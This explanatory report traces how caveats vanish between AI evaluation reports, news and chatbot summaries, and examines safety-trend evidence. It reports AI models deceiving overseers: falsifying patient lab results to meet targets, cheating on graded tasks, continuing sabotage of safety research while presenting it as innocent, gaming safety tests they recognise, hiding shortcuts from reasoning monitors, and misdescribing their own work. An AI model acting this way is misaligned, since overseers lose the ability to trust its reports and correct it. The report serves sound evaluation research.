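*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them to find out where exaggeration enters health news. The study covered 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper by giving more direct advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying animal research to people. Each type of exaggeration appeared in between 33% and 40% of the releases.

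Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the earlier study with press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories in each study that exaggerated.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | Odds ratio | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 6.5 | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
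| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 20 | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Animals to people | 86% | 10% | 56 | 72% | 9% | 27 |

In 2011, 81% of stories overstated a causal claim when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Exaggeration was therefore about four and a half times as common. The odds ratio is roughly 20, because it divides odds of about 4.3 to 1 by odds of about 0.22 to 1, and it is easy to misread as "20 times as common". The odds ratio of 56 is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

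If we apply the 2011 percentages to the number of stories in each group, between 71% and 86% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, so journalists don't deserve most of the blame. Sumner and colleagues held scientists, who usually approve the releases about their own work, mainly responsible.

The result for advice did not replicate, and Bratton and colleagues suspect the definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist added a warning not to eat too much, the coders had to record the warning as exaggerated advice.

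It is plausible that exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news, because journalists rely heavily on press releases, but these studies can't prove it or show how strong the effect is. The exaggeration wasn't assigned at random, so the exaggerated releases may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the stories. Some papers may be easy to overstate, and a journalist who read only the paper could overstate it in the same way as the press officer. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to reporters in interviews.

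*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases. The researchers suggested adding a statement to about half of them on whether the study could show cause and effect. Press officers rejected some of the suggestions, and some of the other releases already contained such a statement, so the two groups differed less than planned. Such a statement appeared in 15% of the news stories in the group with suggestions and 10% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

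The researchers also compared releases by what they contained, ignoring the random assignment. When a release included the statement, 20% of the stories did too, compared with under 1% when the release left it out. This comparison can't prove cause either. Most of these statements were caveats, and about 80% of stories omitted them even though the press office had supplied them.

Newsrooms also strengthen claims on their own. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) examined medical news on the website of the official journal for German physicians. Of the 78 headlines that stated a cause without qualification and had a matching press release, only 32 had a release that was equally strong. Another 18 releases reported only an association, and 14 said that one thing "could" cause the other. Some of the headlines may have been justified, since the site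 also covered randomised trials.

Unlike universities, AI companies often write both the technical report and the announcement. Reporters can also read the system card directly, so the announcement may matter less than a university's press release. Still, some news stories about METR's time horizons and Anthropic's blackmail tests left out the same caveats as the organisations' own announcements. This resembles the pattern in health news, but two cases don't show how common it is in AI news.

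### From one person to the next

Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, which work like the game "telephone". In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) recruited 154 people for 14 chains of eight positions. Seven chains were about nuclear power and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four documents, about 1,500 words in total, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. That person wrote a message for the next, who read only that message and wrote another.

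At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person read both the original documents and the latest message in one branch, but only the message in the other. The table shows how often statements appeared, vanished or changed each time somebody passed a message on. It also shows negative statements as a share of all positive and negative statements.

| Measure | Nuclear power | Food additives |
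|---|---|---|
| New statement appeared | 45% | 37% |
| Existing statement vanished | 37% | 35% |
| Statement became distorted | 43% | 46% |
| Negative share | 74% | 65% |

The two topics did not differ significantly in how often statements appeared, vanished or became distorted. People started from balanced documents but wrote mostly negative messages about both topics, though the level of negativity differed between them.

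The negative share rose as the message travelled in the nuclear chains, but showed no significant trend in the food chains. Jagiello and Hills attribute this contrast to dread, the fear people have of risks that seem catastrophic and outside their control, but their data don't quite establish that. A direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, and a trend can be significant for one topic and not for another even if the true trends are the same. Nuclear power also differs from food additives in many ways besides dread.

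The 37% figure gives a sense of how quickly a caveat could disappear. Suppose a caveat has a 0.37 chance of vanishing each time somebody passes the message on, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of surviving n steps is then:

0.63^n

The chance that the caveat is still included is 63% after one step, 40% after two, 25% after three, 16% after four and about 10% after five. If people also distort statements as often as they did in the experiment, the chance that the caveat arrives intact after five steps is below 1%.

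Assuming a constant rate of loss is a simplification. In an earlier experiment, *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), people passed information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, along 15 chains of up to ten people. The losses were heaviest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and three reached the last, all of them distorted. A caveat that survives the first couple of retellings may therefore last longer than a constant rate implies.

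The chains also differed in what information they kept. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth. Two people who hear about the same AI test through different friends might therefore have very little information in common.

Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones. When an AI result is alarming, a reassuring caveat such as "the company was fictional" may likewise be less likely to be passed on than one that makes the result sound worse, such as AISI's warning that its monitor probably missed some of the cheating.

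But people who thought triclosan was less dangerous tended to keep the positive statements and drop the negative ones, although the correlation between a speaker's opinion and this filtering was weak (0.25). Filtering by opinion may describe AI news better than a general preference for bad news does. When Anthropic announced perfect scores on its blackmail test in 2026, some reporters left out the caveats that made the news less reassuring.

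Moussaïd and colleagues also estimated how much a message changed the listener's opinion. If a is the danger a person perceives beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is the negative share of the message, then on average:

new opinion = a + 0.45(m − a)

Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to about 0.53. They are then likely to pass on a somewhat more negative message than they would have before, so bias can grow along the chain even if nobody intends to mislead.

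Seeing the source again improved accuracy. At the sixth position in Jagiello and Hills's chains, the distortion rate was 61% in the branch that saw only the message and 20% in the branch that also saw the original documents. However, the second branch's messages were not detectably less negative.

Seven chains per topic are too few to support Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that seeing the originals again was ineffective in reducing bias. In a simple comparison between two groups of seven, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.6 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still useful reduction in bias.

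Unlike the people in these chains, people online can forward the exact words and look up the source. A screenshot keeps every caveat in the picture no matter how many people forward it, but it leaves out everything that was cropped.

Few people seem to look up sources. According to *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), readers clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of page loads, and in 0.13% on mobile devices. Many of those readers probably wanted a quick fact and had no reason to doubt it, so people may check a surprising news story more often. In theory, independent checking could matter a great deal. In a computer simulation in *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception* (Moussaïd, 2013), clusters of like-minded people formed when the simulated people listened to their neighbours and rarely searched for information themselves.

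### Headlines, clicks and shares

Many people who share a news story haven't opened it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of forwarded links were shared without a click. Unread sharing was more common for politically extreme content and content that matched the user's own politics.

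Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere. The data also covered only Facebook and concerned political content. But the researchers expect similar behaviour on other platforms, according to *Will you read past this title*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

If close to 75% of shares of AI stories come from people who haven't read them, most people who spread a story never see the caveats in its body. For example, someone who shared CBS's story about GAO's chatbot test without reading it would have passed on the headline's implication that asking a chatbot was enough to get an attack plan.

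Publishers also have some incentive to write negative headlines. Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, used to randomly show visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

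The 2.3% is a relative increase. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. The effect is small, though it could add up for a site with millions of readers.

The main finding has held up in two checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reported that 22% of the experiments might not have been properly randomised, probably because of a fault in the system that stored copies of web pages. Robertson and colleagues left out the doubtful experiments and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used two language models to judge the headlines' meaning, whereas the original study had counted words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but there was no evidence that positive ones got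 fewer.

The Upworthy results don't support the idea that editors remove caveats because fear attracts clicks. Words related to fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to what Robertson and colleagues had predicted, and words related to sadness increased them. Longer headlines also got more clicks. An editor who cuts "in a test" from a headline about AI might therefore gain no clicks. However, Robertson and colleagues did not measure the effect of caveats, and Upworthy's headlines were unusually wordy.

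Sharing may work differently from clicking because other people can see it. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier research linking fear and anger to sharing, and suggest that these emotions may matter more when people decide what to show others. Another study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, found the pattern its title describes. A frightening story about AI could therefore spread widely even if relatively few people clicked on its headline.

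### Chatbot summaries

When a chatbot summarises the original report for a reader, the findings no longer pass through a press office or newsroom, but the summary can still omit the caveats.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether each summary broadened a conclusion by dropping the quantity or group to which a result applied, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One study had found that a diabetes drug worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were or could be receiving other treatment as well. The summary called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

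The results varied greatly between models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to summarise the abstracts without introducing inaccuracies, 93 of its summaries contained one. This increase of 73 percentage points was the largest they reported for Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the smallest was 26 points.

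Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, but this doesn't prove that they were equally faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 summaries with broad conclusions, twice the number of abstracts that had them, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Asking a model for accuracy made the problem worse overall, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

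They also compared language models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with press officers or general reporters, who have more reason to make research sound exciting.

Peters and Chin-Yee's method counts some changes that most readers would consider harmless. If a paper said that coffee "did not" increase a heart problem and the summary said that it "does not", they counted this as an overgeneralisation. They accept that broader statements are sometimes justified, but argue that someone who asks for a summary should get the conclusion as the paper stated it.

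The same kind of change could easily happen to an AI evaluation. A summary of AISI's cheating test that said "AI models cheat" would leave out how often the models cheated and in what test setting, and would put the result in the present tense. The summary would be short and easy to remember, but a reader could not recover the original finding from it.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and AI companies have since released much more capable ones, so the percentages may be far too high for the chatbots people use now. But progress may not have solved the problem, since most of the newer models in this study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

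### How much of this applies to AI findings

The evidence is strongest for the step from evaluation report to headline, because anyone can compare the two. Coverage of AISI's cheating test, Anthropic's blackmail test and METR's time horizons shows that caveats disappear, but not how often.

People collect striking headlines and ignore dull, accurate ones, so a random sample of AI coverage might look considerably better than the examples they collect. Researchers could measure this with the method Sumner and colleagues used for health news, by listing the caveats in every evaluation report from a given year and counting how many also appear in the announcements, stories and headlines.

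The claims about what happens after publication are mostly inferred from research on other subjects. People probably share AI stories without opening them, but the 75% figure from Facebook may be too high for AI, which is less partisan than the topics shared there. Negative wording probably attracts some extra clicks, though its effect at Upworthy varied by topic. The chatbot evidence is more comparable because evaluation reports resemble scientific papers, but the tested models are old.

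Private conversation is the hardest step to judge. In the diffusion chains, researchers chose the subject and participants couldn't send each other a link. Someone who tells a friend about an AI test has usually chosen to bring it up, and may know more about it or have a stronger opinion than the participants did. More knowledge might help the caveats survive, since better-informed participants in Jagiello and Hills's experiment passed on less negative messages. A strong opinion might instead lead the speaker to leave out whatever doesn't fit it.

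## Why published results rarely show whether models are getting safer

Even someone who reads every caveat in an evaluation report may be unable to tell whether models are getting safer. A report usually describes a few models at one time, but measuring a trend requires at least two results that differ only in the model tested. Few published results meet that standard, and even those can mislead if the newer model recognises the test or has learned it.

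### What a valid trend needs

The Gray Swan test behind Cawley's December 2026 TechRadar story about cheating compared rival models with each other, although the story's summary line, "The end of reward hacking?", suggests a change over time. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That gap doesn't show whether either company's models cheat less than they used to.

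Readers can't fill in a missing comparison with a result from a different test. A Ukrainian account of the Gray Swan results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice described in November, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Comparing Opus 5.5's 30% with Fable 5.2's 4.1% would suggest that cheating had fallen sharply, while comparing Opus 5.5's 4.1% with Fable 5.2's 10% would suggest that it had more than doubled.

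Results show a valid trend only if testers use the same measure, scenarios and scoring rules for every model. They also need the same kind of access to each model, must put equal effort into testing each one, and should state how uncertain their results are.

Similar-looking scenarios can produce very different results. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave models two nearly identical data-analysis tasks. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

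The same model can have different protections depending on how people access it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with default content filters that OpenAI's own developer service does not have.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), a study of Google's downloadable Gemma models, shows how much results depend on the tester's effort. A standard set of harmful requests succeeded against the first Gemma model 5.2% of the time. An automated search for better attacks raised the rate to 21.3%. A tester who used the standard requests one year and the search the next could report that an unchanged model had become about four times as vulnerable.

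To see why uncertainty matters, suppose an older model fails in 8 of 200 runs and its successor in 4 of 200. The rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, and the developer could truthfully announce that it had halved. If the runs are independent, the usual 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The estimated fall is 2 ± 3.3 percentage points, a range from a rise of about 1.3 points to a fall of 5.3. The results are therefore compatible with the successor being much safer or slightly less safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 4% to 2%, the testers would need roughly 1,140 runs of each model.

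Even a real fall can coincide with more harm if use grows: when the failure rate halves and use triples, incidents rise by half.

### Nine model families on one test

Li and colleagues met most of these conditions by running older and newer models from nine families through the same 40 scenarios, a benchmark they call ODCV-Bench. In each scenario, an agent has a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients so that they would pass.

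Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to meet the target and one that only mentions it, so a model normally completes 80 runs. A panel of AI models rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and a run counted as a violation if its median rating was 3 or more.

| Model family | Versions | Older model's violation rate | Newer model's violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
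| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four. This count is not very informative because most of the changes could be chance. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than sampling noise. The decrease for Claude Opus was from one violation in about 80 runs for the older model to none for the newer one.

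The results look better when measured by the average severity of the runs, which fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro. GLM's average roughly halved, from 1.96 to 0.92. A writer could therefore honestly report either that no family clearly improved, based on how often models broke the rules, or that three did, based on how badly they behaved.

The comparison is strong evidence that a newer model isn't automatically better behaved, but weaker evidence about how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Li and colleagues say that nobody should use it to estimate that rate or to certify a model as safe. They invented the scenarios, used one fixed set-up and had no human check the AI judges' scores, although in 96.5% of runs at least three of the four judges agreed on whether there was a violation. Even Opus 4.7's perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9% across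 similar scenarios.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra tested four generations of Gemma, released between 2024 and 2026, with the same automated search for attacks. A small AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives the results under two definitions of a successful attack, and the last column gives the result for the standard requests.

| Model | Harmful answer, after search | Any answer except a refusal, after search | Harmful answer, standard requests |
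|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

All three columns show Gemma 3 as the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 as the least, so safety did not improve steadily. But the numbers depend heavily on the definition of "attack success rate". The first version of the paper used the term for all answers that were not refusals, while the November 2026 version uses it for harmful answers only. A reader who compared Gemma 2's 45.5% from the first version with Gemma 3's 33.7% from the later one would conclude that Gemma had become safer, although it had become more vulnerable under either definition.

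Mitra also withdrew a claim of statistical significance, which had come from a software error. With only three searches per model, even complete separation between two generations could not reach the conventional threshold for significance. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every search, which makes the pattern believable but not certain. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so generation was not the only difference.

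The overall rate hides opposite changes in individual categories. Between the first and fourth generations, the success rate of cybercrime attacks fell from 70.4% to 1.9%, while that of misinformation attacks rose from 7.4% to 52.8%. These category results are less reliable than the totals. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the small judge had labelled harmful, and labelled only 34 of them harmful.

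### Britain's results on safeguards and sabotage

The summary of AISI's 2025 trends report has a section headed "Model safeguards are improving, but vulnerabilities remain". Computer Weekly's headline, "AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body", kept only the first half. The article did report that testers had got past every system's protections and that the protections varied widely.

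AISI's main evidence of progress was that the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. That result concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Computer Weekly wrote that the time had increased "across multiple model generations". AISI had compared only two systems, and it did not name them or their developers. If they came from different companies, part of the gap could exist because one had invested more in defence. AISI found large differences of this kind even between recent models tested on the same category of request. The apparent trend therefore depends heavily on which two systems are compared. AISI also warned that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on what testers measure.

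The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* allows a closer comparison because it gave four models from one developer the same kind of test. The models acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios, and none sabotaged the research unprompted.

In a second test, the institute gave each model a history in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the work, to see whether the model would continue it. Of the two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 4%. Of the two newer models, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as innocent in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for the two older models.

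A journalist could accurately report these results as showing that the models' behaviour had stayed the same, improved or got worse. Spontaneous sabotage stayed at zero. The two newer models almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had. One of the newest models was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage. The continuation test gives less direct evidence of danger than the test for spontaneous sabotage, since a model may seldom inherit a half-finished act of sabotage. The institute had also expanded its tests since publishing early results in November 2025, so readers can't simply join the two sets of figures into a longer trend.

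### When models recognise the test

All four models in the sabotage study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to. This ability seems to be spreading. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the research lab Neo Research had found it in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

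Greater awareness can create a safety trend out of nothing. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate u when it doesn't recognise a test and at rate a when it does, and it recognises a share q of tests. The measured rate is:

(1 − q)u + qa

Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests (u) and 7% of those it does (a). These were Fable 5.2's cheating rates without and with the benchmark line in peralice's experiment. If the share of tests the model recognised rose from 20% to 80%, its measured cheating rate would fall from about 29% to 12%, even though its behaviour outside tests would not have changed.

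Safety tests may make models look either safer or less safe than they are in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warned that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect, which would make it look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI, found the opposite gap. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, when an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests.

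Telling the agents that they were in a test did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the test measured changed it substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, a model might see an obstacle as a test of persistence when the testers wanted to know whether it would stop.

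This may help to explain peralice's result. The added line stated that Fable 5.2 was in a benchmark that measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at what the testers wanted. If future models become better at guessing the purpose of tests, their scores could rise even if they behave no better in real use. The earlier scores would then have been too low, and the trend would exaggerate the improvement.

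A joint experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how much a model's behavior can depend on how it believes it is scored. According to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, and that the company's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then promised a supervisor not to edit a file, although the task required editing it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only one of these rates would badly misjudge how the model behaves under the other belief.

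### When models have learned the test

Testers need to reuse scenarios to measure a trend, but published scenarios can enter the training data of later models. A newer model may therefore have been trained on the test, unlike the older model it is compared with.

Suppose an older model fails 30% of the time on each scenario in a 40-scenario test. Its successor has learned the right response to ten of the scenarios and never fails those, but otherwise behaves identically. Its measured failure rate would be a quarter lower, at 22.5%, even though it had not improved in any situation outside the test.

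Li and colleagues published all of their scenarios so that others could check and reuse them, which is good scientific practice but will make later comparisons on ODCV-Bench harder to trust. Anthropic gave the same warning about its near-zero blackmail rates. Developers could also deliberately train for a known test. Abraham and Bucknall warn that if regulators relied on a fixed set of prompts to detect changes in a model, companies might optimise for those prompts while the model's behaviour changed in other situations.

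None of this shows how much contamination has affected any particular safety trend. A test the developer has never seen avoids contamination, but outsiders have to trust the tester's account of what was in it.

### When the measure loses sight of the behaviour

Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like a big improvement, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

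If both percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts before the change, 89 were open and 11 unmentioned. Afterwards, there would have been about 35 open and 20 unmentioned. The total would have fallen by 45%, less than the headline measure suggested, while unmentioned shortcuts would have risen by more than three-quarters. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have missed that increase. Google cited this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

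People can make a similar mistake when they check results by hand. At first, peralice thought that Fable 5.2 was "almost unbelievably honest" and that the automated graders had wrongly marked some of its runs as cheating. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, saying they used slightly different numbers from those in its code. Fable 5.2 still cheated less often than Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, but peralice concluded that it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much.

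### Models and thresholds that change without notice

Developers can replace a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to models and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published evaluation. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, but a researcher who tested "deepseek-chat" twice could easily have tested two different models and attributed the difference in results to chance or to a new safeguard.

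Changes to the system around a model are harder to see, because a company can alter filters, hidden instructions or the rules for which model handles a request without changing the model's name. Eight of the nine developers kept public release notes, but only two specifically flagged changes relevant to safety. Six had terms of service that could discourage outsiders from running their own benchmarks. Abraham and Bucknall relied on one person's scoring, checked by a co-author, and could see only what the companies made public. Their results show that outsiders can't verify whether a published evaluation matches the current model, but the evaluations may still be up to date.

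An old test result can make a model look safer or less safe than it is now, because the developer may have weakened or repaired a safeguard since the test.

The standards that developers use to judge their models change too. Many developers publish a safety framework, which defines how capable a model must be before it needs extra protection and commits the developer to testing for this. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision identified the changes. The accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general kind of change was counted as enough.

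Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Including the 173 commitments that developers added lowers the share to just under half. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. In their accounts, they failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Google DeepMind, for example, changed the wording of its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The older text referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while the newer text refers only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A developer could report that its model was below the threshold both before and after such a change, but the two statements would mean different things.

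Zhu used AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An unannounced change is not necessarily meant to hide something. The frameworks were public, but few people will compare two long policy documents line by line.

### The best case for improvement

Despite these problems, some protections have probably improved. The evidence is strongest for safeguards against biological misuse on the best-defended systems. AISI's testers broke the earlier system with a publicly known method, but had to invent a new one for the later system. Two systems are a small sample, but around the time of the tests several companies added safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses, which could plausibly explain the improvement. Evaluation awareness is less of a worry here than in tests of spontaneous behaviour,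 because an expert attacking a safeguard does much the same thing as a real attacker.

The results support a narrower claim about Gemma 4, which had the lowest overall attack success rate of the four generations under both definitions. The judge rated none of its answers to attacks in the chemical and biological category as harmful. Violations on ODCV-Bench were also less severe in three model families, which is encouraging because those models faced the same scenarios as their predecessors.

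The most promising evidence about behaviour in real use comes from OpenAI. After incidents involving a model that worked on long tasks, the company paused its internal use of the model, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the observed failures into new tests. It reported that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, a link that most published scores lack. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that six models behaved better in real use than in comparable tests is also reassuring, but it doesn't measure change over time.

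Outsiders can't easily check either result. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real use is less likely to be skewed by models behaving differently when they are tested, and that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence because users' conversations are private. The developers therefore hold much of the data that could show whether their models are getting safer.

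## What the public believes and how far evaluation news explains it

No pollster appears to have published a poll asking people whether AI models are getting safer. Pollsters have asked Americans many other questions about AI, and the answers became more negative between 2025 and 2026. Evaluation news may have contributed, but people had other reasons to view AI more negatively over the same period.

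### The turn against AI

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes the clearest reversal. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. By May 2026 it had risen to 39%, about where it had been in 2023. That eight-point rise is far larger than sampling error would produce in a survey of 3,270 people.

Opinion among adults under 30 worsened earlier and more sharply. The share who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

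Quinnipiac University found a similar change. The share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this "an 11% increase", but it was a rise of 11 percentage points, or a 25% increase.

The difference between the 55% who chose "more harm" in Quinnipiac's March poll and the 39% who did in Gallup's May poll probably comes mostly from the answer options rather than a large improvement in opinion. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, while Gallup also let them choose equal amounts of each, and 52% did.

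In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys to see how much such differences matter. All five found more negative views than positive ones. Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to take surveys, because volunteers can give very misleading results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. YouGov, which conducts polls for The Economist and CBS News, lets people sign up for its panel, so its figures deserve somewhat less weight.

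The table shows three of Roser's five surveys and two others. The February survey is from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and the September survey is from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Main choices | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 | Negative, positive or equally mixed impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
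| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm, more good or equal amounts | 39% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Negative or positive impact on society | 39% | 11% |

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, when concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The wording had changed a little, as in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which may have brought milder uses to mind.

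Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but fewer want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in mid-September that most people worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than end it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll later that month that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

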